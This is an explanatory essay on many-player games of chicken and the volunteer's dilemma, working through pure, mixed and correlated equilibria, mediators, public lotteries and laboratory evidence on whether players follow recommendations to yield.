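# How to settle who yields in many-player chicken: signals, conventions, turn-taking and leaders, with the case of AI developers

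## Why does chicken with many players need a way to settle who yields?

In the game of chicken, two players each choose whether to yield or press on. Each would like the other to yield, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The name comes from a contest between two drivers on a collision course, in which a driver who swerves loses face, but both may die if neither swerves. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove or the snowdrift game. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. In chicken, as MathWorld's *Chicken Game* notes, the better choice depends on the opponent, and each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

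The laboratory experiment in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) used the following payoffs for the game. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 presses on | Player 2 yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 presses on | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Player 1 yields | 3, 9 | 7, 7 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This matrix has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which no player chooses at random. In one, player 1 presses on and player 2 yields. Player 1 gets 9 and would get 7 by yielding, while player 2 gets 3 and would get 0 by pressing on. The other is the same with the roles reversed. Both are asymmetric because particular players yield while the others press on. Mutual yielding gives each player 7, but it is not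 an equilibrium because either player could get 9 by pressing on.

There is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If player 2 presses on with probability *p*, player 1 expects 9(1 − *p*) from pressing on and 3*p* + 7(1 − *p*) from yielding. These are equal when *p* = 2/5, so player 1 then has no reason to prefer either choice. If both players independently press on with probability 2/5, neither can gain by changing, and each expects a payoff of 5.4. An equilibrium in which every player independently presses on with the same probability is called a symmetric mixed equilibrium.

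The mixed equilibrium is appealing because it treats identical players identically, so nobody has to say which of them should yield. But both players press on 16% of the time and both yield 36% of the time. Each player gets 5.4 points on average, while either pure equilibrium gives the pair an average of 6 each. When Duffy and Feltovich's subjects had no outside advice, the mixed equilibrium described their behaviour fairly well, though not perfectly.

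### More than two players

In many-player chicken, a player does better by pressing on when few others do so, and better by yielding once enough others press on. Peña and Nöldeke (2023) give a precise version in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*. They define the private gain as a player's payoff from yielding minus their payoff from pressing on, for a given number of other players who yield. In their many-player snowdrift game, the private gain is positive when few others yield and negative once enough of them do. They also require that everyone does better when all yield than when all press on, and that a player who switches to yielding raises the combined payoff of the rest.

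The simplest case is the volunteer's dilemma, in which one player who yields secures the benefit for everyone. Diekmann introduced it in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). An online glossary of game theory, in its entry *Volunteer's Dilemma*, gives the example of a neighbourhood that has lost its electricity. The company will send a repairer if at least one resident telephones. If somebody calls, each caller gets 4 and everyone else gets 5. If nobody calls, everyone gets 0. With *n* residents there are *n* pure equilibria, one for each possible caller, and each resident prefers those in which somebody else calls.

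Public business often has the structure of chicken. *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, a chapter hosted by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes two small fishermen who earn 10 each and face an invasion of foreign trawlers. Lobbying the government for protection costs 4 in all. If neither lobbies, each man's income falls to 2. If one lobbies alone, he keeps 6 and the other keeps 10, so each would lobby if the other didn't, but would much rather leave it to him. In the mixed equilibrium, there is a one-in-nine chance that neither lobbies, although both know that lobbying would save them a combined 16 in income at a cost of 4.

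In the mixed equilibrium, the chance that nobody volunteers rises as the group grows. Diekmann's *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (1993) gives the probability that each of *n* players free-rides as (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), where *U* is the benefit and *K* is the cost of volunteering. In the power cut *U* is 5 and *K* is 1, so each of two residents stays off the telephone with probability 0.2 and each of five with probability 0.67. The chance that nobody calls is then 4% with two residents, 13% with five and 17% with ten. Each resident's expected payoff is 4, the same as from calling for certain, so having neighbours who might call brings no advantage. *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2026), which starts from the ordinary game, notes that a common probability makes expected payoffs equal again but leaves open the possibility that no one volunteers.

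People do somewhat better than this. Diekmann gave students in Mannheim a version with a benefit of 100 and a cost of 50. In equilibrium, 50% of players free-ride in pairs and 84% in groups of five, but he observed 39% and 72%. If five such students choose independently, nobody volunteers in 19% of groups, exactly one does in 38%, and at least two do in the remaining 43%, when one would have been enough. The chance of no volunteer is only a little lower for pairs, at 15%. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in later experiments. Each person volunteers less often in a bigger group, as theory predicts, but researchers typically do not find the predicted fall in the chance that somebody volunteers.

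The number of players does not seem to be the main obstacle in ordinary chicken either. In *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken* (Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir, 1996), players could signal before each round whether they meant to cooperate. Two-person and four-person groups both cooperated considerably more than players in a contest between two teams of two, although the team contest posed a coordination problem of the same size as the four-person game. The bigger problem is that people who choose separately often end up with the wrong number of yielders.

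### Five players, ten equilibria

Suppose five players are in a game of chicken where more than one must yield. If *m* players press on, each of them gets 14 − *m*² points and each player who yields gets 10 − *m*². The 4 extra points for pressing on are the pressing bonus. The damage *m*² falls on everyone and grows faster than the number of players who cause it.

| Players pressing on | Each yielder gets | Each player pressing on gets | Total for all five |
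| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 49 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 38 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 4 | −6 | −2 | −14 |
| 5 | – | −11 | −55 |

The equilibria depend on whether a player does better by pressing on or yielding when *k* of the other four press on. A player who presses on brings the number pressing on to *k* + 1 and gets 14 − (*k* + 1)² points. A player who yields leaves it at *k* and gets 10 − *k*². The difference is 3 − 2*k*, so compared with yielding, pressing on gains 3 points if nobody else does it and 1 point if one other does. It loses 1 point if two others do, 3 if three do, and 5 if all four do.

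So exactly two players press on in every pure equilibrium. If fewer than two press on, a yielder would gain by pressing on. If three or more press on, each of them would gain by yielding, because at least two others are also pressing on. If two press on, each gets 10 and would get 9 by yielding, while each of the three yielders gets 6 and would get 5 by pressing on. There are ten ways to choose two players out of five, so there are ten such equilibria.

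A yielder deciding whether to press on should hold the other four players' choices fixed and compare its payoff with what it would get one row down the table, since its own switch adds one to the number pressing on. Comparing payoffs within a row can mislead it, because in every row with both kinds of player, those who press on get 4 points more than those who yield. When two press on, they get 10 each and the yielders get 6, but a yielder who joins them gets 5. Some writers do compare within a row. Szilagyi (2007), in *Agent-based simulation of the N-person chicken game*, plots the payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the share of the group that cooperates, and requires cooperators to earn more when that share is low. That works well for large groups, such as a city's commuters choosing between cars and mass transport, because one person's switch hardly changes the share. With five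 players, one switch changes it a great deal.

The same expression gives the symmetric mixed equilibrium. If each player presses on with probability *p*, each expects 4*p* of the others to do so, and the average gain from pressing on is 3 − 8*p*. This is zero when *p* = 0.375. On average, 1.5 of the others then press on, with a variance of 4 × 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.9375. The expected value of *k*² is the variance plus the square of the mean, or 3.1875. A player who yields therefore expects a payoff of 10 − 3.1875, or about 6.81, the same as a player who presses on.

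The five players average 7.6 in a pure equilibrium, where exactly two press on, and 6.81 in the mixed equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium does worse because the number who press on varies, even though its average of 1.875 is slightly below two. Exactly two press on only 34% of the time, fewer than two 38% of the time, and three or more about 27.5% of the time. Because the damage grows with the square of the number who press on, the extra damage when three or more do so outweighs the damage avoided when fewer than two do.

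The group could do better than any of the ten pure equilibria. If all five players yielded, each would get 10, which is as much as the two favoured players get in equilibrium and 4 more than the yielders get. But this outcome is not an equilibrium, because any one player could then get 13 by pressing on. In the volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, every pure equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Peña and Nöldeke prove that a large class of snowdrift games has too little cooperation in equilibrium. They find a single equilibrium, rather than the ten pure ones and one mixed one counted here, because they consider only equilibria in which all players follow the same strategy. That restriction suits a population of interchangeable animals, but players whom others can tell apart could also use one of the ten pure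 equilibria if they found a way to choose among them.

### Why reasoning does not pick one of the ten

Suppose the five players are perfectly rational, know the payoffs and know that the others are equally rational. Player A looks for an argument that it should be one of the two to press on. Nothing in the game distinguishes A from B, C, D or E, so each of them can use any argument A finds. If all five accept it, all five press on and each gets −11. If they all accept an argument for yielding instead, everyone yields, and then each has a reason to press on. The only conclusion all five can share without having a reason to depart from it is a common probability of pressing on. Diekmann states formally that a theory of equilibrium choice must select the symmetric equilibrium if its answer does not change when someone renumbers the players. He cites the theory of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten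 as the leading example. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024) observes that one might expect or even prefer a symmetric solution to a symmetric game, but in chicken everybody does worse because of that preference.

Talking it over does not remove the difficulty, because the players disagree about which equilibrium to choose. Each player prefers the four of the ten equilibria in which it presses on to the six in which it yields. A, for example, prefers AB, AC, AD and AE. Whichever pair the group considers, three players would rather have another. Each can declare that it will press on come what may, but because all five can do this, the declarations don't settle who yields. The FAO chapter describes the same problem between two players of equal power, where one signals, the other answers with a counter-signal, and nobody can establish who moved first. If the game recurs, a player may even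 gain by pressing on at a loss for a while to earn a reputation for toughness.

A player that yields does worse than those that press on, and also worse than it would expect to do if everyone randomised. It gets 6 in a pure equilibrium, against an expected 6.81 in the mixed one. In the two-player matrix the difference is larger, 3 against 5.4. So the ten pure equilibria are better than the mixed one on average but not for every player, and a player that already knows it will have to yield has a reason to resist any scheme for choosing among them. Yielding is still its best reply, though, once it expects two others to press on.

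Repeated play might settle who yields when reasoning cannot. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) studies a close relative of many-player chicken, in which firms decide whether to enter a market that is worth entering only if few others do. It shows that learning from experience should in the long run sort the players into those who always enter and those who always stay out. Earlier experimental data, however, appeared to fit neither the pure equilibria nor the mixed one. Players who face the choice only once, or for whom a single bad outcome is ruinous, cannot wait for this sorting to happen. Even when players can wait, the outcome may not be the best one. *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma* (Myatt and Wallace) models players who revise their strategies by imperfect best replies, and finds that the long-run volunteer need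 not be the player with the lowest cost.

### What a coordination device must supply

The payoffs don't distinguish the players from one another, so they need something else that does. A coordination device is anything that all the players can condition their choices on and that identifies who is to yield. A player it identifies is a designated yielder. The device need not change the payoffs or punish anyone, but it has to supply a shared observation, a rule that maps the observation to roles, and an expectation that the others will follow the rule.

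The rule that the two eldest press on is clear, but it fails if the players have different beliefs about their ages. If three players each think they are among the two eldest, all three press on and get 5 each, while those who yield get 1 each. A public coin toss has the opposite problem. Everyone sees the same result, but the players can't use it until they know whom each side favours, and two sides can distinguish only two of the ten equilibria.

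The expectation is the hardest part to supply. In the example, the gain from pressing on is 3 − 2*k*, so a player should press on when it expects fewer than 1.5 others to do so and yield when it expects more. A designated yielder that is sure the other four will comply expects two players to press on, so it yields. But if it trusts the other yielders and thinks each of the two favoured players has only a 70% chance of pressing on, it expects 1.4 and should press on itself. Similarly, a favoured player that is sure of its partner should back down if it thinks each of the three yielders is more than one-sixth likely to disobey. Each player therefore has to believe that the others will comply, and since their compliance depends on what they believe in turn, the belief has to be common to the group.

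A device can help only while the game remains chicken. If the pressing bonus rises from 4 to *b*, the gain from pressing on becomes *b* − 1 − 2*k*, where *k* is the number of others who press on. When *b* is above 9 points, this gain is positive even if all four others press on. Nobody then has a reason to yield, whatever the device indicates, and the group needs rewards or penalties instead. The FAO chapter shows that growth in the group can also turn chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost of a public good rises with the number of members while the benefit to each stays the same, eventually no member would pay for it alone.

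Within that limit, players can settle who yields in several ways. A public lottery selects one of the pure equilibria by a random draw that everyone sees, and fishing communities sometimes allot good spots this way. A mediator can instead make the draw in private and tell each player only that player's own recommended action. If each player does best to obey when the others obey, the distribution the mediator draws from is a correlated equilibrium. A focal point is an outcome that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. A convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that each player follows because they expect the others to, though another pattern would also have worked. In some fisheries, for example, the first boat to reach a spot may keep it. Under rotation, the players take turns yielding. A leader, or first mover, publicly commits to an action, and the others then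 choose their best replies. An official announcement names the players who are to yield. If no penalty backs it, it works only through what each player then expects the others to do.

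## How can a random signal or a mediator designate the yielders?

A coin toss is enough to settle chicken between two players. Suppose both see the coin, and both expect player 1 to press on and player 2 to yield if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Neither then gains by departing from the result. In Duffy and Feltovich's matrix, each player's expected payoff before the toss is (9 + 3)/2 = 6, compared with 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium.

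A mediator can do better than the coin by giving each player less information. The mediator must then draw the combination of actions from a correlated equilibrium. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) restates the definition Aumann first gave in 1974. In such an equilibrium, all the players know the probability of each combination of actions, each learns only the action picked for it, and none can raise its expected payoff by departing from that advice while the others follow theirs.

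To write this as an inequality, let *p*(*s*, *r*) be the probability that a given player's advice is *s* while the other players' advice is the combination *r*. Let *u*(*s*, *r*) be that player's payoff if everyone complies. Then for every player, every action *s* and every alternative *t*,

Σ *p*(*s*, *r*) × [*u*(*s*, *r*) − *u*(*t*, *r*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the combinations *r*. It covers only the cases in which the player hears *s*, so it takes account of what that advice reveals about the others. A player who hears "yield" can infer that somebody else has probably heard "press on", and this is what makes yielding worthwhile. The condition rules out gains to one player acting alone, but two or more players might still gain by disobeying together.

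Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the inequality, and so does every public lottery over Nash equilibria. The 1974 definition let players learn more than their own advice, but Aumann shows that the two definitions allow the same distributions. More elaborate messages don't enlarge the set either, by Roger Myerson's revelation principle, which Ray (2002) cites in *Multiple Equilibrium Problem and Non-Canonical Correlation Devices*. If players can sustain a pattern of play by reacting to messages of some kind, they can also sustain it by obeying plain advice.

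### Four conditions for two players

Let *d* be the probability that the mediator tells both players to press on, which would lead to disaster. Let *v* be the probability that only player 1 hears "press on", *w* the probability that only player 2 does, and *y* the probability that both hear "yield". There are four conditions, one for each player and each piece of advice.

| Player | Advice | Obeying is at least as good if | Simplified |
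| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Press on | 9*v* ≥ 3*d* + 7*v* | 2*v* ≥ 3*d* |
| 1 | Yield | 3*w* + 7*y* ≥ 9*y* | 3*w* ≥ 2*y* |
| 2 | Press on | 9*w* ≥ 3*d* + 7*w* | 2*w* ≥ 3*d* |
| 2 | Yield | 3*v* + 7*y* ≥ 9*y* | 3*v* ≥ 2*y* |

A mediator who never recommends disaster meets both "press on" conditions. The "yield" conditions limit how often the mediator can recommend that both players yield. With the fair coin, *v* = *w* = 1/2 and the players are never both told to yield. If the mediator gives probability 1/3 to each of the three outcomes other than disaster, all four conditions still hold, and each player's expected payoff is (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or about 6.33.

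*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a device that does this without a human mediator. The paper's payoffs differ slightly from those used here but lead to the same four conditions. The device works like drawing one of three cards, high, middle or low. Player 1 learns only whether the card is high, and player 2 learns only whether it is low. Player 1 presses on if the card is high, player 2 presses on if it is low, and both yield if it is the middle card.

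Suppose player 1 learns only that the card is not high. The card is then equally likely to be middle or low, so player 2 is equally likely to yield or press on. Player 1 expects (7 + 3)/2 = 5 from yielding and (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5 from pressing on, and therefore yields. If player 1 knew the card was middle, it would press on and get 9 instead of 7. The extra third of a point, compared with the coin, therefore depends on hiding from player 1 whether the card is middle or low.

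The probability of mutual yielding, *y*, can go somewhat higher, but not above 3/7. Adding the two "yield" conditions gives 3(*v* + *w*) ≥ 4*y*, and *v* + *w* is at most 1 − *y*. At the limit, each player's expected payoff is 45/7, or about 6.43. *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions* (Kar, Ray and Serrano, 2005) proves that the limit is *B*/(*B* + 2*T*) in games where mutual yielding gives the highest total payoff. Here *B* is what a player saves by yielding to an opponent who presses on, and *T* is what a player gains by pressing on against one who yields. In this matrix *B* is 3 and *T* is 2.

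### Five players and a hidden draw

In the five-player game, a public lottery can pick one of the ten possible pairs at random to press on while the other players yield. Each player then expects 7.6 points, the average per player in any pure equilibrium, and nobody gains by disobeying the lottery.

The group would do even better if only one player pressed on, with a total of 49 points rather than 38. But if everyone knows that only one player will press on, each of the other four gains a point by pressing on too. A mediator can therefore recommend pressing on to a single player only some of the time, and must not reveal when it is doing so.

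Suppose the mediator first draws the number of players who are to press on, then picks those players at random. The next table shows the temptation that each number creates.

| Players advised to press on | Total payoff | Yielders | A yielder's gain from pressing on instead | Yielders × gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 1 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | −3 | −6 |
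| 4 | −14 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 5 | −55 | 0 | – | 0 |

A player told to yield will obey if the last column, averaged over the mediator's possible draws, is zero or less. Draws with more yielders get more weight in this average because a player is more likely to be told to yield in them.

If the mediator names one player to press on with probability *r* and two players otherwise, a player told to yield has no incentive to disobey as long as 4*r* − 3(1 − *r*) ≤ 0, so *r* can be at most 3/7. (The same fraction appeared in the two-player matrix by coincidence.) At this limit, a given player has a 3/7 × 4/5 = 12/35 chance of being told to yield while one other presses on, and a 4/7 × 3/5 = 12/35 chance of being told to yield while two others do. A player told to yield therefore considers the two cases equally likely. Pressing on would gain it a point in the first case and lose it a point in the second,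 so it expects 7.5 points whether it yields or presses on. If *r* were higher, it would expect more from disobeying.

A player who hears "press on" has an easier decision, because at most one other player will press on and so obeying is better whichever number the mediator drew. The average total is (3 × 49 + 4 × 38)/7, or 42.7 points, about 8.54 for each player.

No other correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total. Recommending that everyone yield adds only one point to the total compared with naming a single presser, and it nearly quadruples the figure in the last column. To offset that increase, the mediator would have to name two or more pressers much more often. Treating the players unequally doesn't help either, because if the mediator shuffled their names before each draw, the average total would stay the same and obeying would still be worthwhile.

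The hidden draw also helps the yielders, who do worse in a pure equilibrium than if everyone randomised. Under private advice at the 3/7 limit, a player told to yield expects 7.5 when it decides, against 6.81 in the mixed equilibrium, though it may still end up with 6.

After a public draw, by contrast, every player knows what the others have been told, so their play must be a Nash equilibrium. A public draw can still do better than 7.6 by naming one player to press on for certain and leaving each of the other four to press on independently with probability 1/6. Each of those four then expects 1.5 others to press on and is indifferent, so this is an equilibrium, and the players average 8 points. No other Nash equilibrium has a higher total. Independent randomising keeps players partly uncertain about who will press on, but it is wasteful because three or more press on 13% of the time. The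 mediator keeps the yielders uncertain while ensuring that only one or two players press on.

### How much a mediator can gain

Private advice can improve on independent randomising in far more games than these, as Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) show in *Extreme Equilibria* with a counting argument. If each of *n* players has two actions, there are at most 2*n* obedience conditions, so for almost any goal the best correlated equilibrium puts probability on at most 2*n* + 1 combinations of actions. When all *n* players randomise independently, all 2^*n* combinations have some probability. With three players that is 8 combinations against a maximum of 7, and with five it is 32 against 11. A mixed equilibrium in which three or more players randomise is therefore almost never the best available, whatever the goal, although the better equilibrium may be a pure one that needs no mediator.

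For games with interchangeable players, Rudov and colleagues also describe the best symmetric device. Someone selects an urn at random, and each player draws a ball from it, marked with an action, without replacement. The players know how likely each urn was to be selected but not which one was. With two actions, the device never needs more than three urns. The five-player mediator above needs two. One holds one "press on" ball and four "yield" balls, and the other holds two "press on" balls and three "yield" balls.

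The players may not need a trusted outsider. *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game* (Mitsche, Saad and Saia, 2013) cites an algorithm that lets a group simulate a mediator by exchanging messages, even if a limited fraction of its members try to sabotage it. The paper also cites a warning that a badly designed mediator can leave a group worse off than any Nash equilibrium would.

The gain over a pure equilibrium is limited, though. In the five-player game, the last column of the table equals 15 − 13*m* + 2*m*², where *m* is the number of players advised to press on. This curve bends upwards, so its average is at least as high as its value at the average *m*. If *m* averaged less than 1.5, the column's average would be positive and the yielders would disobey. The mediator therefore can't bring the average number of pressers below 1.5. The device with *r* = 3/7 brings it to 1.57,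 compared with two in a pure equilibrium.

The same argument applies to a group of any size, provided each additional presser reduces the gain from pressing on by the same amount. In such a game, private advice lowers the average number of pressers by less than one. That reduction may be valuable when a single presser does great damage, but it can't turn an equilibrium with forty pressers into one with ten.

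Mitsche and colleagues find much larger gains in an extended version of the El Farol game. In the original game, a bar in Santa Fe is pleasant unless too many people go. In the extended version, it is also unpleasant if too few go, which is an important difference from chicken. Staying at home costs each person 1. Going costs *c* if the bar is empty, and the cost falls steadily to zero at the ideal attendance, then rises again. The population is so large that no single person affects the attendance.

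When *c* is above 1, the best mediator sometimes advises everyone to stay at home and otherwise advises a large share of the population to go. In one of the paper's examples, with figures filled in, going to an empty bar costs 2.1, going to a full one costs 1, and the ideal crowd is 90% of the population. In the best Nash equilibrium everyone's cost is 1, the same as staying at home. The mediator advises everyone to stay at home with probability 1/12 and otherwise sends 90% of them to the bar, which lowers the average cost to 0.175. A person told to stay thinks there is a 48% chance that the bar is empty, so going would cost 0.48 × 2.1, or about 1, which is no better than staying.

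When *c* is 1 or less, Mitsche and colleagues prove that the best mediator does no better than the best Nash equilibrium, because someone told to stay home has no reason to fear going to an empty bar. Chicken fits this case, since pressing on pays best when nobody else does it. A mediator does beat every Nash equilibrium in the large-population example in Rudov and colleagues, but there, as when *c* is above 1, the action is unattractive if hardly anyone takes it. Their model and the El Farol model both give a fixed payoff to those who stay out, whereas in many-player chicken the yielders share the damage. Still, these results agree with the limit of less than one presser, which is negligible in a huge crowd.

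### Committing before the advice arrives

A mediator might achieve more if players had to commit before hearing their advice. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, compare this arrangement, called coarse correlated equilibrium, with ordinary correlated equilibrium, in which each player can reconsider after hearing its advice. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player chooses in advance either to follow whatever advice comes or to opt out and take one fixed action without learning the advice. The condition for every fixed action *t* is the same inequality as before, but the sum now runs over the player's own possible advice *s* as well as over *r*.

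In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its advice. This can be a weaker condition than ordinary correlated equilibrium, because the benefit of obeying one piece of advice may offset the temptation to disobey another. Suppose a mediator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the three ties at random. A player who hears "rock" knows that the other will also play rock, so it would switch to paper, and the scheme is not an ordinary correlated equilibrium. It is a coarse one, because a player who must decide beforehand gains nothing from always playing paper.

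In chicken, however, the change makes no difference, because there are only two actions. A player who opts out to press on every time behaves differently only when its advice would have been to yield, so the new condition is identical to the old "yield" condition. The limits stay at 6.43 for two players and 8.54 for five.

Soft correlated equilibrium, described in *A generalization of correlated equilibrium* (Forgó, 2010), does change the result. Each player either agrees to follow an umpire's advice blindly or remains free to choose any action except the one suggested. Chicken has only two actions, so a player who declines must always do the opposite of the advice. To press on when advised to yield, a player would also have to yield when advised to press on, which would lower their payoff.

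In the two-player matrix, this lets the umpire recommend mutual yielding with probability 5/9 instead of 3/7, which gives each player about 6.56 points on average. The improvement is much greater with five players. The umpire can name one presser five times out of six and two otherwise, which gives each player an average of 9.43 points, compared with at most 10 if everyone yields.

But somebody has to enforce the rule. With those odds, a player who could decline and then press on every time would average 10 points. The umpire must either prevent this or be able to undo it, and a mediator who only gives advice can do neither.

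Forgó (2017), in *On the enforcement value of soft correlated equilibrium*, measures how far the scheme falls short of direct control in congestion games, where a player's result depends on how many others choose the same option. The enforcement value is the best total that anyone could impose divided by the best total the scheme can sustain, so it equals 1 when the scheme loses nothing. For the class of two-option games that includes *n*-person chicken with linear payoffs, Forgó finds a value of exactly 2, which means that in the worst such game the scheme achieves half the best possible total, however many players there are. The five-player example loses only about 6% of the best possible total, but it is outside that class because its damage grows with the square of the number who press on.

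Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg consider an intermediary who acts for the players and can direct all the others against any player who leaves the arrangement. Each player then has reason to stay if it receives at least what it could guarantee itself against the worst the others can do. In the five-player game that is −6 points, the payoff from yielding while the other four press on, so the intermediary could have all five players yield and get 10 each. The threat is hard to believe, because the four who carried it out would get −2 each.

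### Advice that everyone ignores or inverts

If a mediator cannot punish, a correlated equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. It does not ensure that anyone will obey. Ray points out that there is always also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the advice. If the others ignore it, a player learns nothing from its own advice about what they will do and may as well ignore it too. The players are then back in the original game, with all its equilibria. In the three-card device, Boufous and colleagues find three equilibria in which no player randomises. In one, the players obey. In each of the other two, one player always presses on and the other always yields, whatever the card.

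With a mediator, the players no longer have to agree on who yields, but they do have to expect one another to follow the advice. That should often be easier, since each player has the same chance of being told to yield and nobody has to accept a fixed role. Experiments would have to test whether people actually form this expectation.

Players might also coordinate on doing the opposite of what the device recommends. In an example from Ray, each player gets 6 points if both yield and nothing if both press. If only one yields, the presser gets 7 and the yielder 2. The device tells both players to press one time in five, and splits the remaining probability equally between the two pure equilibria, in which one player presses and the other yields. Obeying is an equilibrium in which each player averages 3.6 points. Doing the opposite is also an equilibrium, and each player averages 4.8 points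 because both yield whenever the device tells both to press.

This doesn't threaten the devices worked out above, which never recommend disaster, though it is awkward for anyone who thinks the advice carries its own meaning. If everyone inverted the three-card device, the players would collide one time in three, and a player expected to press on would do better to yield. If everyone inverted the five-player advice, three or four players would press on each time, and each of them would again prefer to yield. Ray concedes that players would normally avoid a device as poor as the one in his example, and suggests that a third party might have its own reasons for wanting the outcome.

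He also shows that richer messages can remove the inverted equilibrium. The mediator replaces "press on" and "yield" with three neutral signals for each player, two of which stand for the same action. The extra signal gives a player slightly more information about the other's position. In a suitable version of chicken, this is enough to make inverting the code unprofitable while obeying it remains a best reply. By the revelation principle, richer messages don't expand what players can achieve in equilibrium, but they can change which other equilibria exist alongside the intended one.

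Kar and colleagues prove that a designer who knows the game is chicken, but not the exact payoffs, cannot guarantee a chosen correlated equilibrium that includes some mutual yielding and no disaster. No single set of rules makes the chosen equilibrium the only Nash equilibrium outcome for every possible set of payoffs.

The argument relies on a condition that Eric Maskin showed to be necessary. If a change in payoffs makes no alternative more attractive to either player relative to the chosen outcome, the rules must still produce that outcome. In a matrix that pays 5 each for mutual yielding, 7 to a lone presser, 1 to a lone yielder and nothing in disaster, the *B*/(*B* + 2*T*) limit on mutual yielding is 1/5. Adding 2 points to every payoff except those in disaster gives Duffy and Feltovich's matrix. The chosen outcome involves no disaster, so it gains the full 2 points and no alternative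 gains more. By Maskin's condition, the rules must therefore keep mutual yielding at 1/5 or less, even though the new payoffs permit 3/7.

Kar and colleagues mention ways around the result. Under mild conditions, which chicken meets, a designer can guarantee an outcome as close as desired to the intended one. A single communication scheme can also produce the whole set of correlated equilibria, but it does not determine which one the players reach. The theorem therefore rules out only a perfect guarantee when the designer does not know the payoffs, and that is more than most designers would need. The equilibrium in which players ignore plain advice is still the bigger practical problem.

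### Where the odds come from

All the calculations so far assume that the players agree on the odds. According to Aumann, this agreement does not have to come from a mediator. In his model, players start from the same probabilities and then receive private information of any kind. If each maximises its expected payoff given what it knows, and this is common knowledge among them, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Nobody needs to toss a coin, because the randomness in the model represents the players' uncertainty about what others will do. He concludes that equilibrium follows from the Bayesian view that people should attach probabilities to everything, including each other's choices.

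The starting point is called the common prior assumption, which Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, describes as controversial. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that the model can be interpreted in two ways and that neither supports the conclusion. The model may only record what the players now believe about the game and one another, in which case there was no earlier stage at which they shared a prior, and an assumption about that stage means nothing. If the earlier stage was real, the players must once have held identical probabilities, even about their own future actions, and Gul does not regard this as a Bayesian view.

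Aumann had argued for both assumptions in 1987. He wrote that probabilities are unlike tastes, because we criticise people for wishful thinking and ask experts for unbiased estimates, but nobody can be an expert on what somebody else should enjoy. He saw no rational basis for two people to hold different probabilities if they have always had exactly the same information. On players' beliefs about their own actions, he said the model takes an outside observer's point of view. A player needs to consider what it might have done with different information, because the other players don't know what information it has.

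He also pointed out that without a common prior, each player in almost any two-player game can rationally expect a payoff as close as you like to the highest one in the matrix. In chicken, both players can then press on, each confident of getting nearly 9, and both get nothing. A theory that allows any beliefs is therefore compatible with disaster as well as with coordination. This is why economists find a common prior useful, although real players may not have one.

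Gul's objection has less force against a real mediator. When someone draws from an urn whose contents and odds are public, there is an actual earlier stage, and the urn determines the prior. Players may still disbelieve the odds or draw the wrong conclusions from their own ball. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos show that different priors and errors in processing information are interchangeable in their effect on players' decisions. A designer therefore has to allow for both in the same way, by leaving some slack.

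A mediator who names one player to press on with probability 3/7 leaves no margin for error. A yielder will disobey if it believes that probability is 1/2, or if it suspects that a player advised to press on might yield instead. The designer can guard against this by naming two players more often. The table assumes that the other yielders obey. Its last column shows how likely each favoured player must be to press on for obeying to remain a yielder's best choice.

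| Chance of naming one player rather than two | Average payoff | Others a yielder expects to press on if all obey | Reliability needed from favoured players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3/7 | 8.54 | 1.5 | 100% |
| 1/3 | 8.33 | 1.6 | 94% |
| 1/5 | 8.04 | 1.75 | 86% |
| 0 | 7.60 | 2 | 75% |

If the mediator always favours two players, it doesn't need to keep their names secret, because a yielder who learned them would still yield. This is the public lottery over the ten pairs. Its payoff is nearly a point lower per player than that of the best private advice, but it still works when each favoured player has a one-in-four chance of backing down.

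## Do people follow a recommendation to yield?

In nearly all experiments on this question, a computer mediator gives two players private advice that they may ignore. In Duffy and Feltovich's matrix, a player who ignores the advice and randomises as the mixed equilibrium requires will still, by chance, follow 40% of the advice to press on and 60% of the advice to yield. Only obedience above these rates is evidence that the advice works.

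### Doubt about the other player

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, used a version of chicken with higher payoffs.

| | Player 2 presses on | Player 2 yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 presses on | 3, 3 | 48, 9 |
| Player 1 yields | 9, 48 | 39, 39 |

Three-quarters of the time, the computer advised one player to press on and the other to yield, favouring each equally often. Otherwise it advised both to yield. If both always followed the advice, each would average 31.1 points, compared with 28.5 from a fair coin toss. According to Duffy and Feltovich, subjects followed the advice roughly 80% of the time and earned well above the mixed-equilibrium payoff, but less than if they had always followed it.

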